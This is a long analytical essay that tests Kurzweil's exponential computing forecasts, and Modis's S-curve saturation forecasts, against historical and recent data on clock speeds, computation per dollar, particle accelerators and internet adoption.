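Growth in processor clock speed appeared to be accelerating shortly before it slowed. In February 2002 the *New York Times* reported that part of an Intel chip had run at 10 GHz. The Kurzweil Library's *The Increase in Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (2002) passed the story on, and its headline fairly described the data. Intel's processors passed 3 GHz in November 2002 but took another two years to reach 3.8 GHz.

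Clock speeds probably stopped rising so suddenly because of the way heat limits a chip. In logistic growth, each step is harder than the last, but a cooling limit hardly slows growth until designers reach it. A chip that gives off half the heat its fan can remove works just as well as one that gives off a tenth. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows that the power used by a chip had also grown exponentially for years before it levelled off. The rise in clock speed had depended partly on using up spare cooling capacity.

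Forecasters who extended the exponential were wrong, but clock speeds up to 2001 showed no slowdown to which a sceptic could have fitted an S-curve.

### What the engineers knew

In February 2001, four months before Intel's 20 GHz forecast, the company's architecture chief, Pat Gelsinger, warned in a paper at the main conference of chip designers that "fundamental power limitations" would restrict designs based on Moore's law, though he expected the law itself to hold for another decade (*Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger 2001). The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported his prediction that, if designers carried on as before, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface by 2015. One of his remedies was to put several cores on a chip, which the industry went on to do.

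That November Intel again named power, heat and leakage as fundamental problems, while aiming for chips ten times as fast. In his talk "No Exponential Is Forever" at the same conference two years later, Moore (2003) charted the power lost to leakage alongside the power that does useful work.

*Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a researcher's later post on the forum LessWrong, found that engineers had understood the limits long before they mattered but had been much less certain whether someone would find a way round them. Dennard's 1974 paper already noted that leakage "does not scale as desired". The 1999 roadmap warned that a "Red Brick Wall", a set of problems with no known solution, could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition brought the possible date forward from 2005 to 2003.

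The researcher was puzzled that power was missing until 2007 from the roadmap's list of reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling. However, the 2001 edition discusses power under a separate heading. It projected that processors that continued to use existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than twentyfold by the end of the period.

That number allows a rough calculation that the curve does not. At a fixed voltage, power is proportional to clock speed. If engineers had made no progress on power and had slowed the clock instead, the 28.8 GHz planned for 2016 would have become about 1.4 GHz. If they had solved the power problem completely, they could have reached the full 28.8 GHz. The range is wide, but it includes the actual figure of 5 GHz, and its two ends rest on stated assumptions about how much progress engineers would make on power.

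The industry may have kept planning for such speeds because the figures were targets. The LessWrong researcher notes that the roadmap describes them that way, although the foreword to ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) also says that the document predicts the industry's main trends. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. The industry may also have learned from experience not to expect Moore's Law to fail. When the researcher asked Dennard whether the plans had been wishful thinking, Dennard replied that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game".

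Both explanations are reasonable for a chip maker, since a target that proves too high can still lead suppliers to develop useful machines. Kurzweil, however, used the same figures to illustrate how reliably technology grows, and a target is not evidence of that.

### Was clock speed the wrong measure?

Defenders of the exponential view reply that nobody needs a fast clock for its own sake. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) makes the same case about transistor counts, arguing that people who buy computers want computational speed and storage, and that only the manufacturer needs to care how a chip provides them.

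Tom's Hardware observed in the mid-2000s that performance had not risen in proportion to clock speed. Intel's 2006 processors outperformed their 3.8 GHz predecessors while running below 3 GHz, because they did more work per clock cycle. Rupp's *40 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* shows that even single-core performance kept rising slightly after clock speed stalled. Kurzweil was also already using a better measure, price-performance, so he did not need to invent one when clock speed stopped rising.

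But clock speed was part of that measure. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* describes computational power as speed multiplied by density, so if speed stops growing, computational power must grow more slowly unless something else makes up the difference. According to Kurzweil's 2005 book, transistors had become about a thousand times faster in thirty years, a doubling every three years, and the cost of one transistor completing one cycle was halving every 1.1 years. On those figures, speed supplied more than a third of the improvement, and without it the cost would have halved about every 1.7 years. The slower doubling of price-performance that he reported in 2024 is at least consistent with such a loss.

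Extra cores make up only part of it. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that some steps in a program have to wait for others. If a share α of the running time can be divided among k cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/k)

*How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (Végh, 2017) applies Amdahl's law to machines with millions of cores. If 90 percent of a program can be divided among cores, sixteen cores run it 6.4 times as fast as one core, and no number of cores can run it more than ten times as fast. A faster clock also speeds up the part that can't be divided. The limit on speedup from adding cores matters less for Kurzweil's purposes than for many others, because the brain he compares computers with also consists of slow parts working in parallel.

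He also argues more generally that when a technology stalls, another will take over. None has yet done so for clock speed. In 2011 the National Research Council noted that many candidates to replace today's transistors also work by controlling the flow of electrons over an energy barrier, and so would face power limits of their own.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results weakens the evidence for a law. Suppose someone plots ten independent trends, each with a one-in-five chance of lasting another twenty years. The chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Pointing to a survivor twenty years later would therefore prove very little, since there would very likely be one even if no law were at work.

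This objection applies less to Kurzweil's claim about price-performance, because he singled out that measure in advance. It applies more to his broader claim. His 2005 book presents exponential growth as a feature of information technology in general and supports this with many charts, including one for clock speed. If clock speed was the wrong measure in 2010, it was also the wrong measure in 2005, and its straight line should not have counted as evidence for the theory then. A defender can drop the clock speed chart, but the case for a general law then has one chart fewer, and the defender needs a reason for including the others besides the fact that their trends have not stopped yet.

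## A century of cheaper computing and the chain of S-curves

Kurzweil responds to cases like clock speed by arguing that engineers switch to another technology when one nears the top of its S-curve. In his account, the S-curves form a chain whose envelope, the line along the top, stays exponential. He counts five links in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. If he is right about this pattern, proving that today's chips are near their ceiling would not refute his forecast for 2045.

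### Five technologies on one curve

The 49 machines that Kurzweil plotted in 2001 begin with the tabulators of the 1890 American census and end with the personal computers of his own day. They also include the relay machines of the Second World War, the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS, and the transistor computers of the first space launches. Moore's law covers only the last stage, the integrated circuit. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 at the latest, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He predicted that engineers would then build circuits in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes, and that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would have a million times the power of a human brain.

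He also claimed that the chain speeds up. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared a mobile phone with the IBM 7094 that he had shared with other students at MIT in the 1960s. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain per dollar, "and we'll do it again in the next 25 years". The first billionfold gain had taken about forty years. A second in 25 years would require computing power per dollar to double every ten months.

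### Lanier's suspicion and Nordhaus's 253 machines

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier suspected that Kurzweil was choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist, he wrote, could plot Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also doubted that five different technologies belonged on one curve. Dinosaurs, he argued, grew larger for a long time, probably faster than linearly, and a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have forecast descendants tall enough to touch the Moon.

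Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the trend becomes clearer as one adds more machines. He also asked whether Lanier really imagined that a device from 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. Nobody thinks so, but that shows only that the curve goes up. The claim about adding machines is more useful because someone can test it.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and estimated what a standard set of calculations cost on each, starting with a clerk working by hand. The cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and nearly all of that fall came after the mid-1940s. For the period before 1945, his regression gives a decline of 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

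On Kurzweil's fitted curve, price-performance improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Even at the upper end of Nordhaus's margin of error, it improved about threefold. Nordhaus warns that his early figures may contain large errors, and he counts running costs as well as the price of the machine, which may explain part of the gap. A calculator of that period still needed a clerk to press the keys. In a comparison that the manufacturer Burroughs published in 1909, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as a clerk without one.

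With more machines on the plot, the trend is therefore sharper after the Second World War but nearly disappears before it. The break around 1944 partly fits Kurzweil's theory that new kinds of technology change the pace, since it came with the first electronic computers. But it means the exponential in Nordhaus's data lasts about sixty years, not a hundred, and the electromechanical link in the chain of S-curves contributes very little.

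Other evidence favours his claim that growth speeds up. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined six long series on storing, transmitting and processing information, and found that shrinking doubling times fit them better than constant ones. But the same would be true of a series that stayed flat for decades and then grew at a steady high rate, so the result does not show that growth speeds up continuously. In Nordhaus's data, the decline in computing costs slowed from decade to decade between 1945 and 1985, then became more than three times as fast, and slowed a little after 1995. Nordhaus could not explain why costs fell so slowly in the 1970s.

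The charge of cherry-picking also applies to the choice of technologies. A reader of *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, fairly complained that critics seldom give examples. Transport is one example. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil says it is at the top of its S-curve because communication now meets many of the needs that travel used to meet. That explanation is sensible, but it implies that a chain of S-curves can stop when people no longer need the next technology. Continuing the chain in computing therefore requires lasting demand as well as ingenuity.

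### Tuomi's dispute over the data

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi compared the popular versions of Moore's law with the historical evidence and found that they did not fit. The economist Arnold Kling summarises the result as a doubling time "perhaps closer to three years" rather than eighteen months, and notes that the difference matters greatly for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's. Over twenty-five years, doubling every three years gives a gain of about 320-fold instead of a billionfold.

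Kurzweil answered in 2003 with a long essay, "Exponential Growth an Illusion?", which defended the trend with further data on hardware. His sources for the chart *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* in his 2005 book were mixed, and included a magazine article, a 1961 report on army computers and several chronologies that enthusiasts had put online.

Nordhaus's larger dataset mostly supports Kurzweil on the pace. The cost of computing halved about every 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980 and every 1.1 years after that, and only the decade from 1975 came close to Tuomi's three years. Tuomi's other argument has held up better. He argued that chips had improved under very special economic conditions, and that forecasters should not treat the improvement as automatic. The research effort behind each doubling of transistor numbers has risen eighteenfold, which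 supports his argument.

### The pace since 2005

Nordhaus's series ends just after clock speeds stalled, so it cannot show whether the chain of S-curves continued. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the series to 2022, using prices and test scores for ordinary processors and for graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the computing power sold in each quarter since 2023 by the money spent on it. The table gives all of these rates as doubling times, alongside the curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001.

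| Period | Hardware | Source | Years to double computation per dollar | On Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Calculators | Nordhaus | No clear growth | 3.1 (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | Nordhaus | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | Nordhaus | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | Nordhaus | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | Nordhaus | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | Nordhaus | 0.9 | 1.4 |
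| 1995–2006 | Computers | Nordhaus | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2005–2015 | Ordinary processors | Coyle and Hampton | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Ordinary processors | Coyle and Hampton | 21 | 1.0 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | Coyle and Hampton | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Kurzweil's curve did well for the two decades around its publication. Since then, growth has been slower than the curve in every row of the table. The 21-year doubling time overstates the stall because it averages four tests, and on one of them the cost of computation rose. Without that test, the doubling time is about eight years, which is still a near halt by this industry's standards.

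The best recent evidence for the chain of S-curves is that GPUs kept improving while ordinary processors stalled. Kurzweil can fairly say that one design took over from another, as he predicted. But this is a weaker example than the move from vacuum tubes to transistors, because GPUs, like ordinary processors, are flat silicon chips that depend on shrinking transistors.

The AI chips of 2023 to 2025 look like a recovery, though Epoch AI measures performance differently from Coyle and Hampton, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. With only twelve quarters of data, the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Nvidia's high profit margins also raise prices, so price-performance understates the technical progress. Epoch AI's *Trends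 in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives the same average, 49 percent a year.

The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 (2025) provides about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 (2016). The pace Kurzweil forecast in his 2009 interview would have multiplied it by about 1,700 in those nine years.

The level of Kurzweil's curve is also too high. It predicts that a thousand dollars will buy 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, the average AI chip sold at the end of that year delivered about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per thousand dollars on eight-bit numbers, the short numbers common in AI. After adjusting for inflation since 2000, that is about 1/150 of the curve's value for 2025, and the curve reaches that level in 2018. The comparison favors Kurzweil because it uses the chips' theoretical peak speed and leaves out the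 cost of the rest of the computer.

The seven-year lag is growing because the real doubling time is about twice the curve's. A constant lag of that size would hardly matter to a forecast of this kind, but if computation per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, a thousand dollars won't buy the 10²⁶ calculations per second that Kurzweil associated with 2045 until about 2090.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and more than half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending rather than cheaper chips. In 2025 dollars, buyers spent about $4 billion on the chips in Epoch AI's data in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Kurzweil's theory allows for growing budgets, but another fifteenfold rise in three years would be much harder to pay for.

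### The criticism from Malthus

Even an unbroken chain of S-curves must end, because matter can do only so much computing. Kurzweil calls this the "criticism from Malthus", after the economist who argued that population outgrows its food supply. His usual example is rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. He accepts that computing has such limits but thinks they are too distant to matter before the singularity.

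Tyler Emerson, commenting on the economist John Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005), passed on figures from Kurzweil's book. A one-kilogram rock would perform about 10⁴² calculations per second if someone could organise all its particles for computing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated an upper bound of about 10⁵⁰ for a one-kilogram computer, which would have to turn its whole mass into energy and would resemble a thermonuclear explosion inside. Kurzweil forecasts that the new hardware produced worldwide in 2045 will perform about 10³⁵ calculations per second, one ten-millionth of the rock's capacity.

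Another commenter, abb1, had objected that anyone who admits a limit is only guessing where it lies. After reading the figures, he granted that they were a much better argument than saying a trend must continue because it has lasted a hundred years. The figures refute a careless version of the saturation argument, which infers from "no exponential lasts for ever" that "this one will stop soon".

But a trend can level off long before it reaches a physical limit. Light travels about a million times as fast as an airliner, yet airliners have hardly become faster since the 1960s because of fuel, noise and the cost of breaking the sound barrier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagrees with Kurzweil on this point in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He credits Kurzweil with knowing that every exponential is "just a sigmoid" (an S-curve) in disguise, and doubts only that present trends will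 continue until they meet fundamental limits. His reasons are mostly about human folly, and his guess that human-level AI was centuries or millennia away now looks far too long. But the history of clock speed supports his narrower claim that trends can stop short of fundamental limits. Clock speeds stopped rising because a cheap fan can remove only so much heat, and they were nowhere near the limits Lloyd calculated.

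### A larger S-curve around the chain

Modis argues that successive S-curves usually add up to a larger S-curve, which also flattens, and he thinks Kurzweil has overlooked this. He cites the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which levelled off after four waves over three centuries, and the growth of Italy's railways, which levelled off after three waves.

Whether the envelope bends depends on how much each technology improves performance and how long it lasts. Suppose that each one multiplies performance by 1,000 over twenty years. That is ten doublings, so the envelope doubles every two years. If the next technology offers only a factor of 100, or takes thirty years to offer 1,000, the doubling time lengthens to three years. A successor can therefore work well and still fail to keep the exponential going. Kurzweil's theory needs each technology to match the last one's gain in the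 same time, and the acceleration he claims needs the gains to keep growing or the intervals to keep shrinking.

Modis estimates how close a large S-curve is to its ceiling from the life cycles of the individual technologies within it. In his model, these life cycles lengthen until the middle of the large S-curve and then shorten again. When they have shrunk to 30 percent of the longest, the large S-curve is at about 87 percent of its ceiling. Kurzweil instead interprets shortening life cycles as acceleration. In 2001 he estimated that the time between major changes of technology was half what it had been a decade earlier.

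Life cycles in computing have recently been getting longer. In Nordhaus's data, the relay machines span five years, the vacuum-tube machines nineteen and the transistor machines twenty-three. Microprocessors have now lasted fifty-five. This is a problem for Kurzweil's theory, which implies that they should have been replaced long ago, but it isn't evidence of saturation by Modis's rule either. Under that rule the longest life cycle marks the middle of the process, and nobody can identify the longest one until later ones turn out shorter.

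Kurzweil and Modis agree that the envelope of the chain is itself an S-curve, but Kurzweil puts its ceiling near the limits of physics and Modis puts it much lower. A chain of S-curves is compatible with either ceiling, so the argument has to depend on what happened to other chains.

### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators had a chain at least as impressive as that of computers. Physicists use them to smash particles together, and the energy they reach decides what they can discover. The radio astronomer Ekers (2009), in *Big and Small*, describes the famous chart of their progress, the Livingston curve. From 1930 onwards each design raised the energy exponentially until it hit a ceiling, and a new design then took over. The envelope rose by a factor of 10¹⁰ in sixty years, with a doubling time of about two years. (Charts of this kind rate a machine with two colliding beams by the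 energy that one beam would need to do the same against a stationary target.)

Ekers stops at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, which was then about to start operating. The envelope had begun to flatten before he spoke and has continued to flatten since. The American Tevatron was colliding protons with antiprotons at 1.8 trillion electronvolts (TeV) by 1987. The Large Hadron Collider reached 13.6 TeV in 2022, and no machine has gone higher. That is about a 57-fold gain on the Livingston scale, where the rating rises with the square of the collision energy. Doubling every two years from 1987 to 2026 would have raised the rating more than 700,000-fold.

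A bigger machine was physically possible. The energy of protons in a ring depends on the strength of the magnets and the size of the ring, so more energy requires stronger magnets or a longer tunnel, and both are expensive. The United States began building an 87-kilometre ring designed for 40 TeV, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. CERN has plans for a ring of about 91 kilometres, but it would not collide protons until the 2070s.

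Ekers explains that money had postponed the problem. When machines became too expensive for a university, nations built them, and when a single nation could no longer afford them, several built them together. After that, there is no larger sponsor. Spending on AI chips has similarly shifted in a few years from laboratories to the richest companies in the world.

Computers help engineers design better computers, and people buy them by the billion, whereas a better accelerator does little to make the next one cheaper. This difference helps Kurzweil's case. The flattening of the accelerator chain therefore doesn't mean that the computing chain will flatten at the same age, but it does show that sixty years of timely successors don't guarantee another. Nordhaus's exponential was about sixty years old in 2006.

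Ekers also cites the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who listed what can happen when a field reaches its ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a new technology starts another exponential. Ekers concludes, in an argument he calls rather simplified, that every active field must be growing exponentially, because the others have died. If that were so, anyone surveying active technologies would find only unbroken chains, however unlikely those chains had been at the start. Particle physics has turned out to be an exception, since it is still active but its progress has plateaued.

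### Signs of a successor

In the past, new computing technologies were already in use before they were needed to replace old ones. Transistors entered computers in the mid-1950s, while the last vacuum-tube machine in Nordhaus's data dates from 1961. Microprocessors appeared in 1971, eight years before the last of his machines with separate transistors. A forecaster can therefore ask whether a possible successor already does useful calculations in machines that people buy. Laboratory results are a much weaker sign that a technology will take over. For example, physicists proposed accelerating particles with waves in a plasma in 1979 and have since used the method to accelerate electrons to about 10 billion electronvolts, but the protons in CERN's collider have almost 700 times as much energy.

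The candidate must also be improving faster than the technology it is to replace. If the old technology is G times better at the start and the doubling times are T(old) and T(new), the new one catches up after

t = log₂(G) / (1/T(new) − 1/T(old))

The computation per dollar of today's AI chips doubles every 1.7 years. A new kind of chip that starts at a hundredth of their level would catch up in about sixteen years if it doubled every year, but would need about eighty-five if it doubled every 1.5 years. Comparing growth rates would have singled out GPUs in advance, because by the early 2010s their price-performance was already growing faster than that of ordinary processors, several years before ordinary processors almost stopped improving on this measure.

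A candidate should also escape whatever stopped its predecessor. Kurzweil's favourite has trouble doing so, because stacking circuits in three dimensions puts more of them under the same surface. Unless each operation also takes less energy, a stack of ten layers has to shed ten times the heat of one. Memory chips, which run fairly cool, now have hundreds of layers, while processors have added only a few. Of the successors that Kurzweil listed in 2001, three-dimensional silicon is the one that has reached mass production.

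Nanotubes are much further behind. In 2019 a team at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, about six times as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. A forecaster can get a starting level from one such chip, but would need prices from several generations of nanotube chips on sale to estimate a growth rate. The formula above would then give a date.

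## Theodore Modis's forecasts of saturation

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecasting consultant, thinks the chain of S-curves has a low ceiling, and he has published enough figures for his forecasts to be tested against later data. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical data in 22 years. He holds that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. In his view, anything that multiplies while competing for a limited resource follows a logistic curve, and people who see an exponential are looking at the early part of one.

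### How much growth remains after the knee

In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's book, Modis rejected the knee for the usual reason, that its position depends on the scale of the chart. As a substitute, he considered how far a quantity had risen toward the ceiling of its S-curve when people began to find its growth explosive. If that share of the ceiling is always about the same, anyone who accepts Kurzweil's claim that we are at the knee can work out how much growth is left.

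In his 2012 chapter, Modis set the upper limit for the knee at about 13 percent of the ceiling, where an S-curve visibly departs from the exponential it first follows. He set the lower limit at 10 percent because, he argued, nothing below that share of its final size can have a serious impact on society, just as rabbits can still eat a small seedling. He compared these limits with three real cases he had also used in 2006.

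| Case | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2006 | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% (in 1950) or 8% (around 1650) | 8% |
| Cumulative US oil production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per processor | 3% | 11 to 12.5% |

From the 2006 figures, Modis concluded that a quantity at its knee could grow by a factor of less than 30, or 100 at the very most. By 2012 he placed the knee at 7 to 13 percent of the curve's ceiling, so he lowered the limit to about 14-fold (1/0.07).

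Three cases are very few, and Modis placed the knees by judgement. In both 2006 and 2012 he took the present as the knee for transistors, assuming five more doublings the first time and three the second. His knee therefore moved with the present, as Kurzweil's did. Calculating the percentage also requires knowing the ceiling, so the method cannot help a forecaster who doesn't know it.

Transistor counts have since passed the limit. Intel's most complex processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, so a limit of fourteen times that is about 43 billion. Apple put 57 billion on a single chip in 2021.

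Modis also applied his rule to supercomputers. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that their speed would grow exponentially until 2045 and reach 6 × 10²³ operations per second. Under his rule, speed could then increase by less than two more orders of magnitude, so he put the final ceiling below about 10²⁵, far short of the 10⁵⁰ that Kurzweil forecasts for the distant future. But in this version of the argument, Modis concedes all the growth Kurzweil needs up to 2045.

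### The ceilings and later data

Modis made his clearest forecast about the internet, writing in 2012 that the rush was over. He said that use had already reached its ceiling of 72 percent of the population in the United States, would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union, and would grow from 18 to 33 percent in the rest of the world over ten years. He based this on *The end of the internet rush* (2005), which gave 68 percent for the United States, 45 percent for Europe and 8 percent elsewhere. Use outside the United States and Europe more than doubled between the two publications, which should have made him doubt that the boom was over.

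In 2005, Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing*, a survey of twelve large markets, also found that growth in the number of people online had dropped from 20 percent in 2004 to 5 percent that year.

According to the ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 6.3 billion people now use the internet, or 76 percent of the world. The United States and the European Union have only about 800 million people, so even if all of them were online, at least 73 percent of people elsewhere would be too. A Chinese news report on the same figures, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026), gives 93 percent for high-income countries and 32 percent for low-income ones. Only low-income countries are still near the ceiling Modis expected for the whole world outside America and Europe.

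The table compares his forecasts with later figures. His transistor chart stops at 10 billion, and he allowed at most an eightfold rise, which would be about 25 billion, but he did not print a ceiling. The oil ceiling follows from his statement that production had reached about 20 percent of it by 1951, when Americans had pumped about 43 billion barrels.

| Quantity | Modis's forecast | Later figure | Result |
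|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users, United States | Ceiling of 72%, already reached | About 92% | Too low |
| Internet users, European Union | Little above 67% | Over 90% | Too low |
| Internet users elsewhere | 33% after ten years | At least 73% in 2026 | Far too low |
| Transistors per processor | 10 to 25 billion by the late 2020s | 57 billion in 2021 | Far too low |
| US economic output | Slower growth from 2013 | 2.5% a year in 2013–2024, after 1.9% in 2002–2013 | No slowdown so far |
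| Cumulative US oil production | About 215 billion barrels in all | More than 250 billion by 2024 | Too low |
| AIDS share of US deaths | Levels off at 2.3% in the late 1990s | Levelled off at about 2% by 1995 | Right |
| World population | About 9 billion | 8.3 billion, still rising | Probably too low |

Modis found that a logistic curve fitted American economic output since the 1930s about three times as well as an exponential, by a standard measure of error. This is good evidence that percentage growth had slowed over the century, but not that output was near a ceiling. He put the midpoint of the curve at about 2013. A logistic growing by 2.5 percent a year at its midpoint would still be growing by 1.8 percent eleven years later, and the recession of 2008 makes the years before 2013 a poor comparison for later growth. Growth of nearly 3 percent in 2023 and 2024 counts against his forecast,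 but a decade is too short to show whether it was wrong.

Modis's clear success is his forecast of AIDS deaths. Some people in the 1980s feared that the disease threatened the survival of the species, but the curve he fitted to data up to 1988 gave a ceiling of 2.3 percent of all American deaths. The share leveled off near there, then fell to under 0.2 percent as effective drugs arrived. Modis attributes the plateau to the "subconscious collective concern" of American society, but the timing of infections offers a more ordinary explanation. New infections in the United States had peaked in the mid-1980s, and untreated patients usually lived for about a decade, so deaths were likely to stop rising in the mid-1990s regardless of public concern. The forecast was also partly lucky, because when Modis updated the curve ten years later, he found that officials had revised some of his original figures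 by up to 80 percent.

Modis also claims that road deaths are self-regulating. They fluctuated around 24 a year per 100,000 Americans from the mid-1920s, but the rate is now about half that. He attributes the decline after 1980 to travellers taking planes instead of cars, but Americans drive roughly twice as many miles as they did in 1980. Safer cars and roads are a better explanation, so society never needed to keep the rate at 24.

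### Why the ceilings were too low

Each S-curve describes growth into a particular niche, and new niches opened. In 2005 going online usually meant having a computer and a fixed line. Smartphones made both unnecessary, and Wang reports that 84 percent of people aged ten and over now own a mobile phone. American oil production mostly fell from 1970 to 2008. Drillers then began to extract large amounts from shale, and cumulative production passed Modis's implied ceiling in the mid-2010s.

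Internet use followed something like an S-curve, but with a much higher ceiling than Modis forecast. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) plotted worldwide use on a scale that turns a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent into a straight line, and the points above 9 percent lay close to a line. On that scale, a line through its figures of 35 percent for 2012 and about 39 percent for 2013 reaches roughly 85 percent in 2026. That is nine percentage points too high, a much smaller error than Modis made for most of the world.

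Modis's theory allows for new niches, in which a new S-curve can begin where the last one ends. He expected a second phase of internet growth after about a decade of calm. This is sensible, but it means that a quantity can grow past the ceiling of its current curve. To forecast the quantity, he would also have to know when the next curve starts and how high it goes.

Modis also says his forecasts hold only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that already occur in the data, such as a competitor's new product but not a nuclear war. The oil forecast should have held by this rule, because drillers had been inventing new techniques since 1859. Modis himself acknowledges that "a law that becomes violated is not much of a law."

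However, Modis does not always abandon a curve when the data don't fit it. A chart he drew in 1988 showed natural gas gradually replacing oil as the world's main source of energy. Twenty years later, the world was burning much more coal and less gas than the chart implied. Modis wrote that the gap between coal's actual use and its "naturally declining trajectory" was putting pressure on the system, and that environmentalists would probably express this pressure.

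In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind long-term AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the S-curve needs as much justification as the exponential. They accept it for measures such as the percentage of a population that uses the internet, which cannot exceed 100%. But they write that the model "assumes what it tries to explain" when it is applied to the whole of history.

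Modis constrained his transistor curve to level off by the late 2020s, so the data could influence only its height, not the date of the plateau. He considered that date conservative because Moore expected the end around 2015. He also cited Windows as support. Microsoft had waited longest to replace Windows XP, so he took XP as the midpoint of the series and expected the series to end by the late 2020s. But Microsoft later took six years to replace Windows 10, compared with five for XP, so XP was not the midpoint by his own rule.

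Even when the data really do come from a logistic, early data leave the ceiling very uncertain. If r is the initial percentage growth rate, g the current one and y the current level, the ceiling is

K = y / (1 − g/r)

Suppose a quantity is at 10 percent of its ceiling, so that g/r is 0.9 and K is ten times y. If a forecaster measures g/r 5 percent too low, the formula gives a ceiling of 6.9 times y. If the measurement is 5 percent too high, the formula gives 18 times y, and if it is just over 11 percent too high, the formula gives no finite ceiling. When the quantity is at half its ceiling, a 5 percent error in g/r changes the estimated ceiling by only about 5 percent.

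*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) measured the uncertainty in estimates of an S-curve's ceiling by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. (In 2007 Modis gave the confidence as 95 percent.) The uncertainty grows quickly when the data cover less than half of the curve. But forecasters can't be sure they have half of the curve unless they already know the ceiling.

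These error ranges also account only for scatter in the data, not for the possibility that the growth isn't logistic or that a new niche opens. Modis believed that American internet use had reached its ceiling, so his data should have covered nearly the whole curve, but use then rose 28 percent above that ceiling.

Modis's population forecasts depend heavily on the data he uses. He got a ceiling of about 9 billion people from twentieth-century data. He got 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, plus or minus 75 percent, from data covering the last two thousand years. Even the bottom of that range is almost fifty times 9 billion. Modis suggests that further S-curves could follow the present one and lead from the lower figure to the higher, in which case growth would only pause at 9 billion.

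The forecast also depends on what is counted. In 2007 Modis fitted curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and to its cumulative revenue. The first fit implied that revenue would level off, and the second that annual revenue would soon fall. He favoured the second, as long as the company did not change so much that it became "a different species". Microsoft's revenue has since more than tripled after inflation. Cloud computing arguably made it a different species, but nobody in 2007 could have used that exception to choose between the forecasts.

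Modis warned that all fitting programs are biased toward low ceilings, and that random errors in the data increase the bias. To compensate, he ran several fits and kept the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast of American Nobel laureates was still 18 percent too low after ten years, which he noted was within the expected error.

All this weakens Modis's forecasts much more than it weakens his basic objection to exponentials. He is right that a good exponential fit does not rule out a plateau, and the history of clock speed supports him. But knowing that every exponential ends is not enough to predict when one will end. The forecasters who best predicted when a limit would arrive, such as the engineers who worried about heat in 2001, had measured what would cause it.

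### Milestones from the Big Bang to AI

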